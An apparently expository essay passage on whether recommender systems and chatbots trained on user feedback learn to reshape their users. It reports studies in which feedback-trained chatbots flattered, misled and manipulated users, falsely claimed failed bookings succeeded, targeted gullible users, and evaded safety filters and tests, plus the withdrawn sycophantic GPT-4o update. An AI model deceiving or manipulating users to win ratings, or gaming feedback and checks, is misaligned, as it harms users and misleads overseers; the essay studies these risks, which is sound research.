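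*Do Loyal Users Enjoy Better Recommendations?*, by Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2022), comes closest to testing Russell's claim. They used ten years of records from each of MovieLens, Yelp and two Amazon product categories. They hid each user's last item, trained five standard models on earlier data, and checked whether the hidden item was among each model's top ten predictions. If years of recommendations make people much more predictable, long-standing users should be easier to predict than newer ones. But three of the models predicted long-standing users less accurately, and the other two, which take the order of a user's choices into account, predicted both groups about equally well.

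This is weak evidence against a simple version of the claim. The study compares different people rather than the same people before and after years of recommendations. Long-standing users may also be harder to predict because they have already bought or watched the obvious choices. The datasets consist of ratings, reviews and purchases, whereas Russell was writing about social media feeds. The models predicted recently active users better, which Ji and Zhang take as a sign that interests change over the years.

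The field experiments also give some indirect evidence on whether people with strong political views are easier to predict. In the study by Liu and colleagues, liberals and conservatives chose videos from their own side only about 4 to 5 percentage points more often than if they had chosen at random, so knowing someone's politics did not help much in predicting their next video. But these participants were the most liberal and most conservative thirds of the sample, a much broader group than extremists, and they often could not tell from the thumbnail which side a video was on.

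Platforms might also make people more predictable without changing their tastes. In *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, Lerman (2026) argues that quick, emotional reactions are easier to predict than considered choices, so systems trained to predict behavior favor content that provokes such reactions. Lerman adds that a flood of content leaves people less able to reflect, so they rely more on habit and instinct. The paper supports each step with earlier research but does not measure whether users have become more predictable over time.

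Better measurements seem possible. In *Measuring the Predictability of Recommender Systems using Structural Complexity Metrics*, Abeliuk, Campos and colleagues (2024) estimate how predictable a set of records is by altering some of the entries and seeing how prediction errors change. Researchers could apply such a measure to the same users year after year. They would still have to separate changes in people from changes in what the system shows them, because someone who is shown only sport will produce very regular records whatever her tastes.

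### Why an effect does not reveal an incentive

If a long experiment found that a platform makes its users more predictable, it would show that a shift had happened, and perhaps that the platform gained from it. It would not show that the recommender had learned to cause the shift through training.

X illustrates the difference. Its algorithm changed some people's views, but the published formula does not score a post on what a user believes or clicks on next month. Posts in the algorithmic feeds that Gauthier and colleagues collected had nearly five times as many likes on average as those in the chronological feeds. An algorithm that promotes whatever gets reactions will promote conservative activists if they get more reactions, and users' opinions may then change as a side effect, much as interests drifted under the myopic oracle of Jiang and colleagues. Gauthier and colleagues add that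 the effects may depend on what the platform's owner wants, which is separate from anything the algorithm learns in training.

YouTube's system is a better candidate, because lift does include later rewards. If watching a series gives people a new taste that keeps them on the site over the next few days, the series will get a higher lift and the system will recommend it more. But the series will also get a higher lift if those people would always have enjoyed a long series and had never found one. The first version of the system raised YouTube's measure of long-term satisfaction by 0.21 percent, and the published results do not show whether any of that came from changed tastes.

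The system is also quite small, with roughly 10,000 parameters. It could use features such as a video's topic and a user's demographics to learn that certain topics bring certain people back. It seems less likely to learn a drawn-out strategy like the one in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, where the recommender showed people posts they disliked for several steps.

### Product testing as an outer loop

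Even when a recommender's model predicts only the next click, the company that runs it may select for longer-term results. Companies routinely give different versions to random groups of users and keep the one with the best results. Krueger and colleagues showed in toy environments that this kind of outer selection loop can reveal an incentive that myopic training hides.

Suppose a new version gets 1 percent fewer clicks than the old one on the first day, but changes its users in a way that improves this difference by half a percentage point each day. Over the first two days, the new version averages 0.75 percent fewer clicks, and the company would drop it. Over seven days, it averages 0.5 percent more, and the company would launch it, even if the engineers didn't know why it did better.

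Published accounts show that companies do select recommenders this way. Wu and colleagues used tests of about a week to decide what to launch on YouTube, and they used live experiments to tune the weight given to each goal. They train each candidate on a small share of traffic, such as 1 percent, so they can compare many at once. This setup resembles a population of learners. They also write that Meta, Pinterest and Kuaishou combine short-term predictions using formulas whose weights come from automated search. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a longer test at Pinterest, which ran for two months with about 12 million users in each group. It tested a ranking designed to bring people back to images they had saved.

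If users stay in the same group throughout a test, each version gets the benefit of any change it causes in them. Context swapping would prevent this by moving users between versions, but then the company couldn't measure whether a version keeps its users over time, which is often what it wants to know.

This outer loop may also be weaker than the one in the unit tests. Population-based training copied and altered learners automatically, as often as every step, whereas product teams usually compare versions that engineers designed for some other purpose. A test can select for changing users only if one of those versions happens to change them in a profitable way. Small gains are also hard to detect. The 95 percent confidence interval for YouTube's gain of 0.21 percent ran from 0.04 to 0.38, so a test of that size would probably miss a version that gained 0.05 percent by changing its users.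 However, Kuaishou treats a gain of 0.02 percent in retention as highly significant, and a company that launches many slightly better versions over the years could accumulate effects that no single test revealed.

The effect also depends on what the tests measure. The imaginary news site could raise its accuracy by driving away general readers, but losing them would lower its score on a test that counts total viewing time or retention. A version could still score well on such a test by giving the remaining readers tastes that keep them coming back. In that case the company would be selecting for engagement, and greater predictability would be at most a by-product.

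Nobody appears to have studied whether product testing has selected for recommenders that change their users. Published tests report engagement, satisfaction and retention, which rise in the same way whether a new version serves people's existing tastes better or gives them new ones. The direct evidence for the outer-loop argument still comes from the unit tests and the simulated news site, where researchers wrote the rules for how users change.

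## Do chatbots trained on user feedback learn to influence users?

A chatbot can change its own inputs within seconds, because the user reads its reply before writing the next message. A reply that flatters, frightens or misleads the user can affect every message they send afterward. Whether training teaches a chatbot to use this influence depends on which later events count toward the reward for a reply.

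### From fixed text to whole conversations

Language models first learn by predicting the next word of existing text. Suppose a document contains the sentence "The meeting ended in silence". After the first four words, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and its loss is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to "silence". Training then continues with the document's real next word, whatever the model predicted, so the model can't reduce its loss by making the rest of the document easier to predict. Text that a chatbot writes may end up in a later model's training data, but training doesn't reward the chatbot for that.

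Companies then train the model to give replies that people like. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model usually learns to predict which replies people prefer, and its scores serve as the reward. If each training example is a fixed conversation followed by one new reply, the reply's effect on the user's next message still can't change its reward. But if training covers whole conversations, high ratings for later replies can also reinforce an earlier one.

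Suppose a user rates ten replies from 0 to 1, and the chatbot can behave in three ways:

| What the chatbot does | First rating | Each later rating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives candid advice throughout | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.0 |
| Flatters her throughout | 0.8 | 0.8 | 8.0 |
| Tells her that her friends don't understand her, then gives candid advice | 0.5 | 0.9 | 8.6 |

Training on single replies teaches the chatbot to flatter the user, because flattery immediately gets a higher rating than candor. It doesn't teach the chatbot to make the remark about her friends, because that remark lowers the first rating. Training on the whole conversation can teach it to make the remark, because the remark makes her depend on the chatbot and rate its later replies more highly. Flattery may change her too, but that isn't why a chatbot trained on single replies learns to flatter.

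### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, ran the first direct test of whether chatbots learn to manipulate users for good ratings. They simulated the users, partly because it would have been hard to justify exposing real people to the results. They used four settings:

| Setting | Simulated user | Replies per conversation | What the chatbot learned |
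|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants support for a harmful habit, such as gambling | 1 | To encourage the habit |
| Booking | Wants a flight, room, table or ticket, but the booking tool fails | 2 | To claim success or steer the user away from booking |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to do something harmful, such as start smoking | 2 | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users do it |
| Politics | Reveals a political leaning | 1 | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

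The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training. A language model played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers used the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as good examples and the lowest-rated sixteenth as bad ones, in place of thumbs-up and thumbs-down. They then used a training method called KTO to make the chatbot's replies more like the good examples and less like the bad ones. The updated chatbot produced the next round of conversations.

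Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. One simulated user, a pharmacist, was thinking of selling medicine from her pharmacy to pay for lottery tickets. The trained chatbot called her plan clever and advised her to keep an eye on the inventory so nobody would notice. The same training also made problematic behavior much more common in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

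Most of this behavior was approval-seeking within a single reply. The therapy and politics conversations ended after one reply, so the chatbot had no later rating to gain. In the booking setting, the user couldn't see that the tool had failed, so a false claim of success earned a good rating immediately.

The advice setting comes closest to an incentive for auto-induced distributional shift (ADS). After the first reply, another model estimated how likely the user was to go ahead with the harmful action, and the conversation continued based on that estimate. Users who went ahead had a good experience, which could raise their later ratings. The researchers scored each conversation by its average rating and trained on every reply in it, so the first reply got credit for the second rating. For example, if encouraging someone to smoke earned a 5 and then a 9, its average of 7 would beat candid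 advice that earned a 6 both times.

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setup is unrealistic because they wrote the good experience into the simulation. The result shows that a simple training method can teach a chatbot to change what users do when that raises its ratings. Researchers would also have to train a copy of the chatbot whose replies get credit only for their own ratings to show that the later rating caused the behavior.

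They also tried conversations of up to ten steps, which give influence more time to lead to better feedback. Harmful behavior didn't increase significantly compared with one or two steps, but training was unstable, and they suspect their method was too weak for long conversations. They call what they found "feedback gaming" rather than "feedback tampering" because tampering suggests deeper, more lasting changes, such as to a person's values.

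### Singling out the users who reward manipulation

Many people would give a therapy chatbot a poor rating for encouraging their gambling. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy experiment with two kinds of user. "Gameable" users, whose profiles described them as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, rewarded harmful encouragement. The others, described as independent, preferred sound advice.

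Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, meaning they would give high ratings to harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This earns the most reward because the other 98 percent would give lower ratings if they received the same encouragement.

The chatbot could identify gameable users without being told who they were. In one follow-up experiment with equal numbers of gameable and other users, the two groups' profiles differed only in favorite color, and the chatbot learned to encourage harmful habits in users who liked red. In another, both groups began with identical messages, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by talking to them. It behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with gameable users and 20 percent of those with the others.

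### Safeguards that missed the behavior

The researchers first tried mixing standard safety examples into the training data. This did little to reduce harmful behavior in the therapy setting, even when the examples made up three quarters of the data.

They then used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The chatbot instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such bad weather. A filter or a user is less likely to detect this than a false claim about a ticket that never arrives.

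Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with or flatter users) often showed little change, even in models trained entirely on gameable users. When only 2 percent of users were gameable, the trained model scored no differently from the original. The chatbot behaved badly only with certain users, and the tests didn't include them. Adding safety data to the training made some models score better than before training, although they still encouraged harmful habits.

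The researchers also asked the trained chatbot to write out its reasoning before replying. It almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. They call this "motivated reasoning", but warn that the written reasoning may not reflect how the model reaches its answer.

### When the chatbot cannot tell users apart

Real users don't come with profiles that call them gullible. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the chatbot cannot see which users want validation. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on whole conversations with simulated users, using the user's emotional state at the end as the reward. Some users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They varied the share of these users from 0 to 50 percent and kept everything else the same.

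They tested the trained models on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Other readers had judged half the posters to be at fault. The original model told 34 percent of these posters that they were not in the wrong. Each increase of 10 percentage points in the share of validation-seeking users in training raised this figure by 3 to 4 points. Training with no such users left it almost unchanged.

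Training made the model more likely to side with posters whether or not they were at fault. The gap between how often it sided with each group did not shrink, so it could still tell who was at fault. Its rate of siding with at-fault posters rose by 11 points when they explicitly asked to be told if they were wrong and by 13 points when they made no such request.

When Zhang and colleagues stated each user's goal during training, the model's behavior mostly matched what Williams and colleagues had found. If users wanted validation, it sided with them at least 96 percent of the time, whether or not they were at fault. It was more candid with the rest. The two studies got different results for arbitrary labels. In the earlier experiment, the model learned to target users based on their favorite color, but in the later one, a meaningless tag didn't lead to targeting. Zhang and colleagues tested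 the tag in only one run, which also differed in other ways, so they leave the question open.

Standard tests again failed to detect most of the change. Of six usable chatbots that other developers had trained for empathy, five also sided with at-fault people who asked for honesty more often than their original models did. This evidence is weaker because those chatbots differ from the originals in other ways too.

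Here too, the chatbot adapted to what its users already wanted. But a real service could change its mix of users. Suppose a validating chatbot attracted more people who want validation, and their share of the training data rose from 20 to 40 percent. Based on the experiment, retraining would then make the chatbot side with at-fault users 6 to 9 percentage points more often. This would be covariate shift, a change in who uses the service. The experiment couldn't produce it because the researchers fixed the mix of users in advance.

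### Learning from thanks for failed work

A chatbot that keeps learning from its users creates its own training data. Kongsilp (2026) simulated this in *Learning through Discernment* with small models that worked through 30 tasks a day and retrained every night on the attempts a judge accepted. The study covered 127 simulated deployments, some a year long. In one condition, the judge was a separate model that saw the user's request and reaction but not the result.

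One version of the judge misclassified polite reactions to failed shopping tasks as approval, and three of the five models trained on its judgments collapsed after the first night. A better version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of the five models trained with this version stayed close in performance to models trained on the true results, but they then slowly declined because the judge accepted too few examples.

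In a customer-service test, users couldn't see whether the agent had completed their request. The judge read their reactions correctly, but in 80 percent of the attempts it accepted, the agent had failed and the customer had thanked it anyway. Across the two-week shopping deployments, models whose training examples included more failures ended up performing worse (rank correlation −0.81).

This is ADS because each night's training changes the attempts that the model learns from on later nights. But the shift mostly harmed the model, so it doesn't show that the model had learned to cause the shift for its own gain.

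### What companies train on

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's AI assistant on heart emojis, which users give to about one message in a thousand. They trained a model to predict which replies would get a heart, then used its predictions as a reward alongside scores for helpfulness and safety. In live tests, a small weight on hearts raised the rate of heart reactions by 9.7 percent, and a larger weight by 28 percent. The chatbot's tone also became more positive and bubbly.

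When training put too much weight on hearts, the chatbot began repeating phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!" People often use a heart to end a conversation warmly, so a reply that sounds like a farewell is more likely to get one. This wins approval for one reply but doesn't make the user easier to please later. However, the company chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to still be active in their second week.

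Meta's explicit goal for its social chatbots is engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. For reinforcement learning, Meta used fixed conversation histories and rewarded only the next reply, mostly according to which replies paid annotators found more engaging. It then compared new versions with the current one in seven-day tests on real users. Seven of the eight versions it deployed after the public launch increased engagement, one by as much as 19.4 percent on a measure of how much active users engaged.

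This combines myopic training with a longer outer loop, as product tests of recommenders do. Even if no training step rewarded attachment, a version that made people more attached to it over the week would do better in the test, but so would a version that people enjoyed more.

Nie and colleagues provide some evidence that chatbots change their own inputs. They trained two copies of a model, one on conversations from the latest deployed version and the other on conversations from earlier versions. The first copy scored 10.6 percent higher on the same measure of engagement. One possible explanation is that each version draws people into somewhat different conversations, but users and their interests may also have changed for other reasons.

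The company decided against using predictions of users' reactions directly as the reward in reinforcement learning. Users often skip rating a useful clarifying question and rate the final answer instead, and they tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery is common. The company used two of these predictions, for a thumbs-up and for whether the user would continue the conversation, only to help select training examples. This limits how strongly the model can be optimized for these signals, but the signals still affect training.

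### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company began withdrawing it on April 28.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The company also said that user ratings can favor agreeable answers and had probably amplified the problem. The chatbot's memory of past conversations also made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally.

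OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. Results on its standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the users' response. OpenAI has since said it will treat problems with a model's behavior as a reason to block a release, even when user tests look good.

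The episode is good evidence of immediate approval-seeking but not of a learned incentive to cause ADS. In the training OpenAI describes, the model writes replies to a prompt and each reply is scored, so a reply could score highly by pleasing the user at once. The update may well have changed what people believed or wrote next, but OpenAI published no measurements of this. Its account also does not show that later approval from changed users contributed to the reward.

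The user tests could in principle have selected for longer-term influence, because they also measured usage patterns, but immediate ratings are enough to explain what happened. User ratings are only one possible source of sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) reports that sycophancy often grows when developers train models on people's preferences. But *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that findings on which training stage causes it are mixed, partly because common tests don't separate how strongly a user's claim sways a model from how firmly the model held its answer.

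In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation of the problem, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction instead. This could help if people come to resent flattery, just as a longer horizon can discourage a recommender from showing clickbait. But it could also reward a chatbot for making people easier to satisfy, which a reward for single replies would not do.

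### Changes in beliefs and reliance

There is little evidence on how people change with repeated use, which is what matters for ADS. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of the authors work. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace her value judgments or lead her to act against her own values. The most common severe problem, a high potential for distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

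Some users appeared to have acted on what Claude told them. Some had adopted conspiracy theories that Claude had validated, and others regretted sending personal messages it had written for them. In a separate set of conversations rated by users, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a thumbs-up more often than average. A model Anthropic trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless replies also sometimes favored the more harmful ones.

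Training on such ratings could therefore encourage influence even if each reply gets credit only for its own rating. The share of rated conversations with this potential also seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why. There may have been changes in the models, in which users give ratings, or in how much those users trust AI. The analysis covered single conversations, so it couldn't track individual users over time.

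A 2026 paper in *Science*, cited in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), reported that sycophantic AI promotes dependence and makes people less inclined to act for others' benefit. If so, a chatbot that learned to flatter users for immediate approval could also keep them coming back. A company that selects models for repeated use would then also be selecting for flattery.

A chatbot can also reinforce a user's false beliefs over a conversation without being rewarded for later turns. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that language models should serve users' well-being, describes reports of people whose delusions grew as they talked to a chatbot. These users said they were frightened or unsure of what they were experiencing, and the chatbot kept affirming their interpretation. They then took its support as further evidence that the interpretation was true. A chatbot trained only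 to please people with its next reply could behave this way.

### When a model learns one person's preferences

OpenAI's response to the GPT-4o episode also included more personalization. Gârbacea (2026) argues for this approach in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*. If 60 percent of raters prefer direct answers and 40 percent prefer careful caveats, a model trained on their combined ratings will favor directness and serve the minority badly. A personalized model could give each person what she prefers and keep learning her preferences from her ratings, edits and engagement.

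A model's replies may change the preferences it is learning. Suppose a writer wants blunt criticism but rates praise slightly higher when she is tired. Her assistant starts praising her more, and after some months she expects praise and dislikes criticism. The assistant's record of her preferences is now accurate, but only because the assistant helped to create them.

Gârbacea acknowledges the risks of manipulation and of locking in people's values, and says the main challenge of continuous learning is to separate stable preferences from passing noise. Making this distinction would not help the writer, because her new taste for praise is stable. Gârbacea also proposes limiting personalization with safety rules that apply to everyone. Such rules could stop an assistant from encouraging someone to steal medicine, but they would probably still allow it to praise a writer too much.

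Zhang and colleagues tested personalization by stating simulated users' goals. Users who hadn't asked for validation got more candid answers, but those who had asked for it almost always got it, even when they were at fault. Williams and colleagues expect targeting to get worse if each user has her own version of a model. Outsiders would also find it harder to detect the targeting, since they would have to test each version with its user's history. Both experiments used simulated users whose preferences didn't develop over months of use, so neither tested whether a personalized model would learn to change them.
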